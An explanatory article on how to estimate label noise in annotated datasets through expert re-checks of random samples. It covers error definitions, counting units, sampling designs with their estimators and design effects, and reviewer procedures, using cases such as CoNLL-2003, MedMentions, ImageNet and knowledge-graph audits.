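# Estimating label noise by having experts re-check a sample of annotations

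## Label errors, reference labels and what an audit measures

Developers use labelled datasets to train AI systems and to score finished ones. People label many of these datasets by hand, for example by marking a name in a sentence as a person's or picking the species shown in a photograph. An annotation is one such label attached to one piece of data, and the reference label is the one that counts as correct in the dataset. A system scores a point when its output matches the reference label, even if that label is wrong.

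Sometimes it is not. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, cite estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (Reuters news stories from the 1990s with the names marked), 5.8% in the photograph collection ImageNet, and 23.9% in TACRED, a dataset of relations between entities. Label noise is the presence of reference labels that are wrong under the dataset's own guidelines, meaning the written rules that annotators work from. The noise rate puts a number on it:

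noise rate = units with a wrong reference label ÷ all units

An audit estimates this fraction from a random sample. Experts re-check the sample's labels and use the share of errors they find as the estimate for the whole dataset. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an error and what counts as one unit.

### One sentence and its possible faults

Suppose an article about British betting shops contains the sentence "Anna Reed now works for William Hill." William Hill is a bookmaker named after its founder. In named entity recognition, the annotator marks each name and gives it a type, such as person, organisation or location. In relation extraction, the annotator also records how two entities are connected. The correct annotation labels Anna Reed as a person and William Hill as an organisation, with a "works for" relation from Anna Reed to William Hill.

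An annotator who thinks of the founder instead of the firm will label William Hill a person, which is the wrong type. Rücker and Akbik (2023), whose *CleanCoNLL* is a corrected edition of CoNLL-2003, found this mistake with the same name in the original data. If the marked span covers only "Hill", the boundary is wrong. If the relation is labeled "founder of", the relation is wrong. If nobody marks Anna Reed, the sentence has a missing annotation, which is an entity or relation that is present in the data but never received a label.

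If the sentence is read without the rest of the article, Reed might work for the firm or for a man called William Hill, and no expert can settle which. This is an example of ambiguity, where the data and the guidelines together leave more than one label defensible. In *Different Tastes of Entities*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked computational linguistics students to label the name, and their answers varied widely between the businessman and the bookmaker. More context does not always resolve the ambiguity. Rücker and Akbik describe "Florida Supreme Court", which an annotator can mark as one organisation or as a location followed by an organisation. They had to choose one reading, and generally chose the longer one.

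An expert can often reject a label without knowing the right one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a tree labelled as a strawberry. The label is wrong even if the expert can't name the species.

### Rates per token, per mention and per sentence

The sentence about Anna Reed has eight tokens, counting each word and the full stop. Each row below shows one fault in an otherwise correct annotation and the number of errors by unit.

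| Fault | Tokens | Labelled mentions | Labelled relations | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "William Hill" labelled as a person | 2 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Span covers only "Hill" | 1 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Relation reads "founder of" | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| "Anna Reed" unlabelled | 2 of 8 | 0 of 1 | none left to check | 1 of 1 |

One mistyped name therefore gives a noise rate of 25%, 50% or 100%. Some projects also accept a relation only if both of its entities are right, which changes the zeros for relations in the first two rows to ones. In the last row, an expert who re-checks only the existing mentions finds one correct label and reports no errors, although half the names in the sentence have no label. To catch missing annotations, the expert has to read the whole sentence and count the annotations it should have.

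Corrections to real datasets show a similar but smaller spread. Rücker and Akbik changed 7.0% of the labels in CoNLL-2003, affecting 10.3% of its sentences; in the test portion the figures were 9.4% and 14.2%. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, corrected about 8% of the mentions and about 10% of the sentences in OntoNotes 5.0, the largest English corpus for the task. Per-token rates tend to be much lower, because most tokens are not part of a name and annotators rarely mislabel those. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (Wang and Mueller, 2022) reports that only about 0.05% of such tokens in its CoNLL-2003 comparison carried an entity label by mistake.

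Even with the unit fixed, the count of errors depends on whose rules the checker applies. An earlier team had corrected 186 sentences, or 5.38%, of the CoNLL-2003 test portion, and Wang and Mueller concluded after extensive inspection that this caught essentially every error. Rücker and Akbik changed almost three times that share. The test headline "Soccer - Japan get lucky win, China in surprise defeat" shows how such counts can differ. The original labels make Japan a location and China a person. China is not a person on any reading, but Wang and Mueller say both names should be locations, while Rücker and Akbik label them organisations because they link them to the national football teams.

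Peng and colleagues sampled 200 test entities on which the original labels and CleanCoNLL differ and looked for the cause of each difference. They attributed 80% of the differences to changed guidelines, 9.5% to ambiguous text and 10.5% to annotator error. Since 9.4% of labels changed, annotator error would affect roughly 1% of the test labels. This probably understates the noise rate, because the new guidelines partly served to resolve cases that the original annotators had treated inconsistently. The attribution is also uncertain, because two assessors who classified 50 of the cases reached only moderate agreement. Still, the number of corrections may be several times the number of errors under the dataset's own guidelines.

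### Error and legitimate disagreement

Researchers use the term "human label variation" when annotators give different labels for valid reasons. A label given for an invalid reason is an error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults as typical causes of error. Variation and error look identical in the data because both appear as two different labels on one item.

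Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) devised a way to separate label errors from legitimate disagreement between annotators in *VariErr NLI*. The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second statement follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four judged all the pairs, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

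One premise in the dataset says that newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators had to judge the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the lowest price implies nothing about the highest, and everyone accepted that explanation. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, but both later withdrew their labels. Two of the other three annotators still thought the explanation for contradiction made sense, so a peer vote would count it as a valid label, although the dataset's rule counts it as an error.

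The annotators withdrew 221 of the 1,933 pairs, which removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%). Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained a self-identified error. This figure must be based on withdrawn pairs rather than removed labels, since 129 labels cannot be spread over 188 items. The items came from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, so neither percentage describes natural language inference in general. The more useful result is that items still had 1.5 valid labels on average after the errors were removed. A dataset that keeps one reference label per item therefore drops defensible answers even when it contains no mistakes.

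An expert who would have chosen a different label has therefore not necessarily found an error. Klie and colleagues suggest that on ambiguous items the checker ask only whether the label makes sense at all in its context. How much this distinction matters depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, in which over 30% of examples showed disagreement and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. An auditor who counted every disagreement there as an error would overstate the noise at least fourfold. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. They list ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity alongside plain error as sources of bad annotations, and argue that each needs a different fix.

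### Agreement and correctness

Most teams that check quality do not count errors. They have two or more people label the same items and report how often the labels match. Raw percentages mislead when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), work through a case in which 95% of utterances are statements: two annotators who label at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed 90% is worse than luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

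κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 70% and 54% expected by chance, κ is 0.16 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.35. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

What kappa cannot remove is a mistake that both annotators make. Artstein and Poesio compare them to two witnesses of one event who share a prejudice and are both wrong. A model from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, makes the point in algebra. It treats a label as a number, such as a rating, and splits it into parts:

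Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true value for the item, β the error that comes from the item's own difficulty, ρ the annotator's stable tendencies and σ the slips of the moment. Subtract one annotator's label from another's on the same item and the result is

Y₁ − Y₂ = (ρ₁ − ρ₂) + (σ₁ − σ₂)

The true value and β both cancel, so disagreement between the annotators doesn't measure the error that an item induces in everyone who reads it. If both annotators had the same training and misread the guidelines in the same way, ρ₁ and ρ₂ also cancel, and the annotators agree perfectly even though all their labels are wrong.

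*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two panels of people who rated the same summaries. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, but an automatic judge that looked strongly validated against one panel looked uncorrelated with the other. At least one panel was not measuring what its users thought it measured, and this problem did not show up in either reliability figure.

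Agreement between annotators is still evidence that a label is correct. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) presents a dataset of scientific citations that misrepresent their sources. A machine-learning expert reviewed the cases on which two annotators had agreed and found the labels almost always correct. The sample was small, at most 64 citations, but the result suggests that shared mistakes can be rare when the categories are clear and the annotators understand them. The expert's review was necessary because agreement alone can't reveal shared mistakes.

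### How an audit runs, and how often researchers run one

The auditor first settles which guidelines apply and how to handle ambiguous cases, then chooses the sampling unit, which is what will be drawn at random. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise drawing at least whole sentences when the labels are on spans of text, and whole images instead of single boxes within them, because errors within one sentence or image tend to depend on each other. The auditor then draws units at random with known probabilities, which makes this a random audit. A targeted audit, which checks labels that a model or rule has flagged as suspicious, finds more errors per hour but gives a biased error rate. Experts re-verify the sampled units, marking each label as correct or incorrect and noting any that are missing. Dividing the number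 of errors by the number of units gives the estimated error rate. A confidence interval shows how far chance in the draw could have moved the estimate, and a further correction can allow for the experts' own mistakes.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 mention human annotation or validation. Of those with human annotation, 52% report some measure of agreement and only 18% report an error rate. The survey found 80 error rates, with a median of 6%. Of these, 64 were estimated from a subset of the data, with a median size of 200 items. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and round numbers such as 100 and 200 were common.

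Klie and colleagues computed the margin of error for these error rates and found it very wide in almost every case. For instance, finding 12 errors in 200 items gives a rate of 6%, but is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%. They recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

Some estimates would have been inaccurate even with a larger sample. The makers of TACRED inspected 300 instances and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but a later team checked the entire dataset and put the rate at 23.9%. If the later figure were right and the first inspectors had applied the same standard to a random sample, a result as low as 6.7% would have been almost impossible. The two teams must have differed in what they counted as an error or in how many errors they noticed.

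The survey describes practice up to November 2022, the date of its snapshot of the index Papers With Code. One person coded all the papers. Klie and colleagues consider their picture optimistic because the selection leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a more recent dataset of questions about diseased plants, reports both agreement between annotators and the results of an expert re-check. Three annotators coded 600 images and agreed on 99.3% of disease labels, 93.8% of visual cues and 96.3% of question-and-answer pairs. A fourth expert, who could not see the earlier flags, then reviewed 500 other images and judged 96.2% of them correct. The other 19 images contained an error, one of them serious enough to change the recommended treatment. The 96.2% figure covers only images that no earlier reviewer had flagged.

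## Choosing what to sample and how

A random audit supports conclusions only about annotations that the auditor could have sampled. In the plant-disease dataset, those were the annotations on unflagged images. Before sampling, the auditor has to decide which population the noise rate should describe, which list represents that population, what unit to sample, and how to select units at random.

### The population and the list

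The population may be a whole dataset, its test portion or only the labels that one group of annotators produced. GutBrainIE, for example, is a collection of 1,647 research abstracts about the connection between gut and brain, annotated by experts, trained laypeople and software. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) audits its entity links, each of which ties a mention to an entry in a biomedical vocabulary. A program had made these links only for the 399 abstracts with expert annotations, so the audit's result applies to 11,184 links in about a quarter of the collection.

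Next, the auditor needs a list of annotations to sample from, and flaws in the list carry over into the estimate. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) reports a random audit of 1,000 rows, in which 582 were valid medication mentions with acceptable spans and the other 418 were not counted as evaluable. An auditor who drops such rows ends up with a sample 41.8% smaller than planned and a noise rate for the usable rows only. If the dropped rows are spans that name no medication, they are wrong annotations, and leaving them out hides a noise rate of at least 41.8%.

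### Wrong labels and missing ones

A list of existing annotations has a more basic limit. As with the unlabelled "Anna Reed", an expert who works through it can't find missing labels, only wrong ones. Two measures separate these faults:

precision = correct annotations ÷ annotations present

recall = correct annotations ÷ annotations that should be present

Suppose 20 documents contain 200 labelled mentions, of which 190 are correct and 10 mark words that name no entity. An expert who reads the documents in full also finds 30 entities without a label. Precision is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%, and recall is 190 ÷ 220, or 86%. An expert who checked only the 200 labelled mentions would have reported a noise rate of 5% and missed the 30 unlabelled entities.

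A reader could easily mistake the results of a recent medical audit for evidence of near-perfect recall. In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 53 standard questions about each of thousands of case reports on sarcoma, a rare cancer. They compared its answers with reference answers for 100 randomly chosen abstracts. Both were blank in 4,184 of the 5,300 combinations of abstract and question. In the other 1,116, the model matched the reference 94.9% of the time, and only one of the 57 mismatches was an answer the model had missed. But the annotators had assessed only the model's outputs and had not searched the abstracts for information it missed when it left an answer blank, so, as Reichenpfader and colleagues acknowledge, the audit does not establish recall. Counting the blanks as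 matches would have raised agreement to 98.9%, although nobody had checked them.

To find omissions, someone has to re-read the text. For *CoAM* (2024), a corpus of multiword expressions, two reviewers went through all the annotations, deleting wrong tags and adding expressions that the annotators had missed. A later search for expressions that were labelled in some places but not in others still found 147 inconsistencies. Such a search takes little work, but it can't find an expression that nobody labelled anywhere.

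How much text the expert must re-read depends on the annotation. A sentence is often enough to check a name, though the William Hill example required the whole article. The expert needs the full document when a relation links entities in different sentences, as can happen in DocRED, a dataset with many missing relations.

### The sampling unit

Drawing whole sentences or documents therefore lets the expert see omissions. This adds to the reason Klie and colleagues advise drawing at least whole sentences, which is that errors in the same sentence are dependent, while the simplest formulas assume that errors in different units are unrelated. They caution that this assumption needs more study even for whole sentences, because sentences can share a text or an annotator. In the test portion of CoNLL-2003, they counted a sentence as wrong if it had at least one wrong span, which gave 217 wrong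 sentences out of 3,380, or 6.4%.

An auditor who wants a noise rate per mention can still sample sentences or documents and count the mentions inside them, but the calculation then has to account for the sampling unit being larger than a mention.

### Four selection rules and their estimators

In simple random sampling, every mention on the list has the same chance of selection. If x of n sampled mentions are wrong, the estimated noise rate p and its variance are

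p = x ÷ n

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ n

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to be from the truth. With 12 errors in 200 mentions, p is 6% and the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The formula does not include the size of the dataset. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) confirmed in simulations, using a more elaborate sampling design, that estimating the accuracy of 130 million facts to a given precision took about as long as for 26 million. As a rule of thumb, dataset size starts to matter when the sample is more than a tenth of the data. The estimate is then more precise than the formula suggests, because inspected items are not drawn again.

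Stratified sampling first divides the population into groups, or strata, such as entity types, and draws separately from each. The estimate weights each stratum's error rate pₕ by its share Wₕ of the population:

p = Σ Wₕ pₕ

variance = Σ Wₕ² × variance of pₕ

Suppose 90% of mentions belong to common types and 10% to a rare one. The auditor checks 100 of each and finds 4 errors among the common types and 20 in the rare one. Pooling the counts gives 24 ÷ 200, or 12%, which is far too high. Weighting each error rate by its group's share of all mentions gives 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. A sample of 180 common mentions and 20 rare ones would match the population, so the auditor could pool the counts, but 20 mentions are too few to estimate the rare type's error rate precisely. Weighting also lets an auditor oversample suspected errors without biasing the estimate, provided the selection probabilities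 are known.

Strata make the overall estimate more precise only if their error rates differ. Gao and colleagues grouped entities by how many facts a database held about them. On a set of sports facts, the estimated checking time was 1.90 hours with these strata and 1.85 hours without them, so the grouping saved no time. Grouping perfectly by true accuracy would have cut the time to 1.04 hours, but that requires already knowing the accuracy that the audit is meant to estimate.

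Cluster sampling draws whole groups, such as documents, and has the expert check everything in them. If documents differ in length, giving each the same weight can bias the estimate. For example, suppose a corpus has two documents, one with 90 mentions and 9 errors (10%) and the other with 10 mentions and 2 errors (20%). The true noise rate is 11 ÷ 100, or 11%. But if the expert picks a document by coin toss and reports its error rate, the average result over many audits is 15%.

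There are two ways to repair this. The auditor can keep the coin toss and scale up the number of errors, multiplying by the number of documents in the corpus and dividing by the number of documents drawn and by the total number of mentions. Here that yields either 18% or 4%, which averages to 11% but is never close to it. The better way is to draw documents with probability proportional to their length. The long document then comes up 90% of the time and the results are 10% or 20%, again averaging 11%. For k documents drawn in this way, with error rates p₁ to pₖ, the estimate is the plain average:

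p = (p₁ + … + pₖ) ÷ k

variance = Σ (pᵢ − p)² ÷ k(k − 1)

Two-stage sampling also draws documents by length, but the expert checks at most m randomly chosen mentions in each. The formulas stay the same, except that pᵢ is the error rate among the mentions checked in document i. With m = 1, this is equivalent to simple random sampling. The variance is calculated from differences between documents, not from the number of mentions, so it already reflects any clustering of errors within documents.

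### Why errors cluster

There are good reasons to expect that tendency. An annotator who takes William Hill for a person in the first sentence of an article will probably do so again in the fifth. Projects often give a whole document to one annotator, and Klie and colleagues note that annotators differ in skill and in their biases, so a careless annotator's errors are concentrated in the documents they labeled. Texts from one source also share quirks. In the news stories of CoNLL-2003, a single decision about whether "Japan" in a match report means the country or the team affects every report of that kind. Software repeats its mistakes even more consistently. Martinelli and colleagues grouped the GutBrainIE links by the wording of the mention partly so that curators could correct a repeated mistake for a whole group at once.

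The intracluster correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly errors gather. It is 0 when the mentions in a document are no more alike than mentions from different documents, and 1 when each document is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If the auditor checks m mentions in each document, the variance grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If an audit samples 200 mentions, ten from each of 20 documents, and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The effective sample size is then 200 / 2.8, or about 71 independent mentions. At a noise rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if all 200 mentions were independent.

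Checking more mentions in the same documents helps little. Checking 20 per document doubles the expert's work but raises the effective sample size only from 71 to 83. The effective sample size can't exceed 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, however many mentions the expert checks in those 20 documents. Spreading the original 200 mentions over 100 documents, two from each, gives an effective sample size of 167.

The auditor doesn't know ρ in advance but can estimate it from the re-checked sample. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, use a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

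ρ = [m ÷ (m − 1)] × (variance of the document error rates ÷ variance of the single judgements) − 1 ÷ (m − 1)

In the example with ten mentions per document and 6% noise, chance alone would give the documents' error rates a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. A standard deviation of 12.6 points corresponds to ρ = 0.2.

Marchesin and Silvello also tested what happens when an auditor ignores the design effect. They simulated audits of DisGeNET, a database of nearly three million facts about genes and diseases, using artificial errors so that they knew the true accuracy. When every fact had the same 10% chance of being wrong, correcting for the design effect made almost no difference. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy in 92% of simulated audits with the correction and 93% without it. When the chance of an error depended on the group a fact belonged to, leaving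 out the correction increased the number of unreliable intervals by up to 150%. It also overstated the audits' precision, so they stopped earlier and appeared to need less checking.

We can get a rough estimate of a real ρ from the sarcoma audit. Reichenpfader and colleagues computed their interval with a bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times and records how much the result varies. They redrew whole abstracts rather than single answers, which preserves the clustering, and got a range from 93.0% to 96.4%. Treating the 1,116 answers as independent would have given roughly 93.6% to 96.2%. The difference in width implies a design effect of about 1.7 and, at eleven answers per abstract, a ρ of about 0.07.

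### Eight abstracts from MedMentions

The published quality figure for MedMentions (Mohan and Li, 2019), a widely used biomedical corpus, illustrates these points. Professional annotators marked 352,496 mentions in 4,392 abstracts and linked each one to a concept in the Unified Medical Language System, which combines medical vocabularies into about 3.2 million concepts. To check the annotations, Mohan and Li drew eight abstracts at random, and two biologists who had not worked on the annotation reviewed four each. The biologists agreed with the annotators on 97.3% of the 469 concepts in those abstracts.

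Mohan and Li present this figure as an estimate of precision. They did not evaluate recall, reasoning that no human curator could know the entire vocabulary. The figure therefore implies a noise rate of about 2.7% among existing annotations but does not measure how many mentions the annotators overlooked.

The sample of 469 concepts is larger than the median of 200 in the survey by Klie and colleagues, but the sampling unit was the abstract, and the concepts came from only eight abstracts, with about 59 in each. If errors clustered as weakly as in the sarcoma audit (ρ = 0.07), the design effect would be about 5, and the 469 concepts would be as informative as about 93 independently sampled ones. The standard error on the estimate of 2.7% would then be 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.7. With ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size would drop to 37. Nobody can tell which value is closer, because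 Mohan and Li did not publish the errors per abstract, and eight abstracts would give only a rough estimate of ρ anyway. The result is fair evidence that most of the annotations are right, but it can't distinguish a noise rate of 1% from one of 5%.

It is also unclear what the 469 refers to. MedMentions has 80 mentions per abstract on average, so eight typical abstracts would contain about 640. Either the sampled abstracts were short or the biologists judged each distinct concept once, in which case the figure is not a rate per mention.

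*En-ViMedNER* (2026), a Vietnamese translation of part of the corpus, describes the 97.3% as "inter-annotator agreement". That would be stronger evidence than the biologists' review of finished annotations, because two people labelling the same text independently would have exposed mentions that one of them had missed. Mohan and Li wrote that they were still working on detailed agreement data.

The population also changed, because the translation uses a subset of MedMentions that excludes very general concepts and those outside a set of preferred vocabularies. These exclusions removed 149,214 mentions, or 42% of the total. If annotators were better or worse at labeling broad concepts like "high" or "levels" than diseases and drugs, the subset has a different noise rate from the full corpus. Eight abstracts are too few to estimate the subset's rate separately with any confidence.

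### Fewer entities, several facts each

If clustering costs so much information, the obvious remedy is to check one mention per document. The objection is the expert's time, since much of the work goes into understanding the context, and an expert who has done that can judge a second mention quickly. People who audit knowledge graphs have studied this trade-off most closely. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form subject, predicate, object, such as "Michael Jordan, was born in, Los Angeles". Before checking that fact, the auditor has to establish whether it concerns the basketball player or the computer scientist of the same name. Gao and colleagues timed human annotators and fitted a simple formula:

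time = 45 seconds × number of entities + 25 seconds × number of facts

Two of the timed audits covered a graph of 2.7 million facts about films and actors. One checked a simple random sample of 174 facts, each about a different entity, and took 3.53 hours. The other used a two-stage sample, choosing entities with probability proportional to their number of facts and then checking at most ten facts for each. It covered 178 facts about only 24 entities and took 1.4 hours, 60% less. The accuracy estimates were 88% and 90%, respectively, both with a margin of error just under five points.

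The second sample needed hardly any extra facts because errors barely clustered by entity. Its margin of error implies a design effect of about 1.3, although this estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 24 entities. If ρ had been 0.2, checking seven facts per entity would have more than doubled the variance and cancelled most of the saving.

Combining the time formula with the design effect gives the cheapest number of facts per entity. If c₁ is the time to identify an entity and c₂ the time to check a fact, it is

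m = √[(c₁ ÷ c₂) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

With times of 45 and 25 seconds, m is about 4 for ρ = 0.1 and just under 3 for ρ = 0.2. This fits the simulations by Gao and colleagues, in which checking three to five facts per entity was best on every graph they tried. On one set of artificial data, checking ten or more per entity took longer than simple random sampling.

The savings on other graphs were smaller. These times come from the formula, not from a stopwatch:

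| Knowledge graph | Facts per entity | Simple random | Whole entities, equal chance | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL (sports) | 2.3 | 2.3 hours | 8.25 hours | 1.85 hours |
| YAGO (general) | 1.7 | 0.45 hours | 10 hours | 0.44 hours |

NELL and YAGO have few facts per entity, so checking an entity's facts together saves little work. YAGO is also 99% accurate, so 20 to 30 facts were enough under either method. Drawing entities with equal chance and checking all their facts did far worse because, as in the two-document example, the number of errors found varies with the size of the entities drawn. On the film graph, the annotators gave up on that method after five hours without reaching the target margin.

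The same logic applies to text, where experts spend time reading a passage instead of identifying an entity. In GutBrainIE, Martinelli and colleagues used five strata of entity types, grouped mentions with the same wording into clusters, and checked up to five links per cluster. An expert took about 13 seconds to check a link if the previous one had the same wording, and 25 seconds otherwise. Checking 2,749 links took 797 minutes, 29% less than the estimated 1,125 minutes for the same links in random order. The estimated accuracy was 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 percentage points.

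That comparison holds the number of links fixed, but not the precision. A simple random sample of 2,749 links would have had a margin of about one point. About 134 random links would have been enough to reach 4.7 points, less than an hour's work at 25 seconds each. Clustering can't explain the gap. The sample covered 1,044 different wordings, so even if all links with the same wording had been right or wrong together, the margin should have been under two points. The reported margin therefore looks too wide for the design, and the 29% is a saving in time per link, not in the time needed to reach a given precision.

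## How experts re-check the sampled labels

Reviewers decide which labels in the auditor's sample are wrong. The estimated noise rate depends on who the reviewers are, what they see while judging, and how the auditor combines their verdicts when they disagree. For one part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, changing only the rule for combining verdicts raised the share of disputed questions from 18% to 25%.

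### From recruitment to a final verdict

Reviewers need more expertise or more time than the people who produced or approved the labels. The first reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit, for which the benchmark's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, recruited students from top American universities to solve each sampled question in full.

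Experts also need to know the subject of the items they check. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which developers use to score their models. Their seven annotators were not species experts, though the team tried to give each of them subjects they knew. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder to a non-expert. The team settled on the sidewinder after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

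Reviewers study the guidelines and practise on examples before judging the sample. The auditor can also mix control items with known answers into the real work. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, gave each crowd worker 20 tasks, one of them a control, and kept only the work of people who passed it. Practice also exposes gaps in the rules. Volkov's annotators ran into questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and the team kept revising its guidelines during the work. It is now going back over finished images under the final version. An auditor can avoid some of this rework by testing the rules on items outside the sample.

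The order in which reviewers see information also matters. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which AI models have to change real software and hidden tests decide whether the change works. The tests serve as the reference label. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They first read the instructions, the tests and the reference solution and formed an independent judgement, and only then consulted an automated analysis of the task's possible faults. A reviewer who starts from someone else's diagnosis is likely to look for evidence that supports it, and if all five do this, their verdicts together carry little more information than a single verdict.

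Reviewers then record what is wrong and how serious it is. OpenAI's engineers gave each task a fault category and a severity rating, based on concrete evidence. Without a severity rating, a clumsy sentence counts as much as a test that rejects correct solutions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked all of Humanity's Last Exam and recorded faults separately for the question, the answer and the worked solution. Scoring uses only the question and the answer, so a gap in the worked solution can't lower a model's score. An auditor who counts such gaps as errors overstates the noise that affects scores.

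Even competent reviewers will be unsure about some items. When Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), they told raters to answer "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. Without that option, unsure reviewers have to guess, and nobody can later distinguish their guesses from confident answers.

The auditor then needs a rule for items that remain in doubt. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) set aside the 2% of images on which Volkov's annotators were unsure and found that 11.1% of the rest had a wrong label. The error rate would be 10.9% if all the excluded images were counted as correctly labeled, and 12.9% if all were counted as mislabeled. The choice makes little difference here, but it could matter much more for Zhai and colleagues, who were left with 28% of their questions in doubt.

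Finally, the auditor has to combine the reviewers' verdicts on each label into one. The auditor can take a vote, have the reviewers discuss the case, or send it for further review, as OpenAI's engineers did with disagreements and low-confidence cases. If three reviewers each reject 5% of correct labels by mistake, independently of one another, a rule that rejects a label after a single rejection will reject 14% of the correct labels, while a majority rule will reject less than 1%. However, the majority rule misses any real error that only one specialist can spot.

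### Blind relabelling and visible labels

Suppose an auditor wants to check the label "person" on William Hill in the sentence about Anna Reed. The quick way is to show an expert the label and ask them to approve or reject it. A hurried expert may well approve it, since William Hill is a plausible name for a person. In blind relabelling, the expert instead sees the text without the label and supplies one. An expert who thinks of the bookmaker enters "organisation", and the mismatch reveals the problem.

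In a blind design, a mismatch between the expert's label and the reference label doesn't prove that the reference label is wrong, so someone then has to compare the two, preferably without knowing which is which. Blind re-checking also takes longer. With a vocabulary as large as that of MedMentions, finding the right entry is far more work than confirming a proposed one.

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether that class was present, which let in many errors. Beyer and colleagues show pictures in which the proposed label looked acceptable only because annotators weren't offered a better one. For example, "quill" seems a fair description of something feathery until the annotator sees that "feather boa" is also a class. A school bus was labeled "passenger car" for the same reason. An audit that repeats the original question would probably miss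 many of these errors.

Ding and colleagues studied visible checking on a large scale, for entity linking to Wikipedia rather than to a biomedical vocabulary. They collected about 167,000 judgements from crowd workers on eight datasets. Some links were the datasets' own reference labels, and the others came from two automatic linking systems. Workers could approve each link, replace it with a better page or remove it.

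Workers approved the reference links about 90% of the time in many of the datasets. They approved the systems' links at least as often, even though the same systems score much lower when their output has to match the reference labels exactly. Much of the gap came from entities the original annotators had never marked, but workers also approved many links to a different page from the reference link.

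Ding and colleagues connect these high approval rates with the default effect, people's tendency to accept an option that is already in place. Rejecting a link takes a deliberate decision, and replacing it also takes a search for a better page. The approved links may instead have been good enough, since a link to a country and a link to its football team can both seem reasonable in a match report. The study's design doesn't distinguish between the two explanations because no group of workers linked the same mentions without seeing the existing links.

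The agreement figures don't settle the question either. Three workers judged each link that both systems and the reference labels had produced, and two or more of them declined to approve it in fewer than 5% of cases. Ding and colleagues contrast this with an earlier dataset of Reddit posts, on which annotators working from scratch agreed far less often. But the text was different, and a link that two systems and a human annotator all chose is likely to be an easy one. The study makes it likely that visible checking understates the noise rate, but doesn't measure by how much.

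Workers had no way to add missing annotations. In the news dataset ACE2004, nearly 65% of all the links they approved were missing from the reference annotations. They approved 96.4% of the reference links, but the 3.6% noise rate this would suggest doesn't count the missing ones.

Some designs fall between the two extremes. Beyer and colleagues showed raters up to eight candidate labels at once, including the original label and predictions from several AI models. On 256 test images that experts had labelled, only 28% of the candidates were correct, so a rater who approved everything would have been wrong most of the time. However, raters can't choose a label that isn't offered, and the candidates missed 2.9% of the labels that the experts considered correct.

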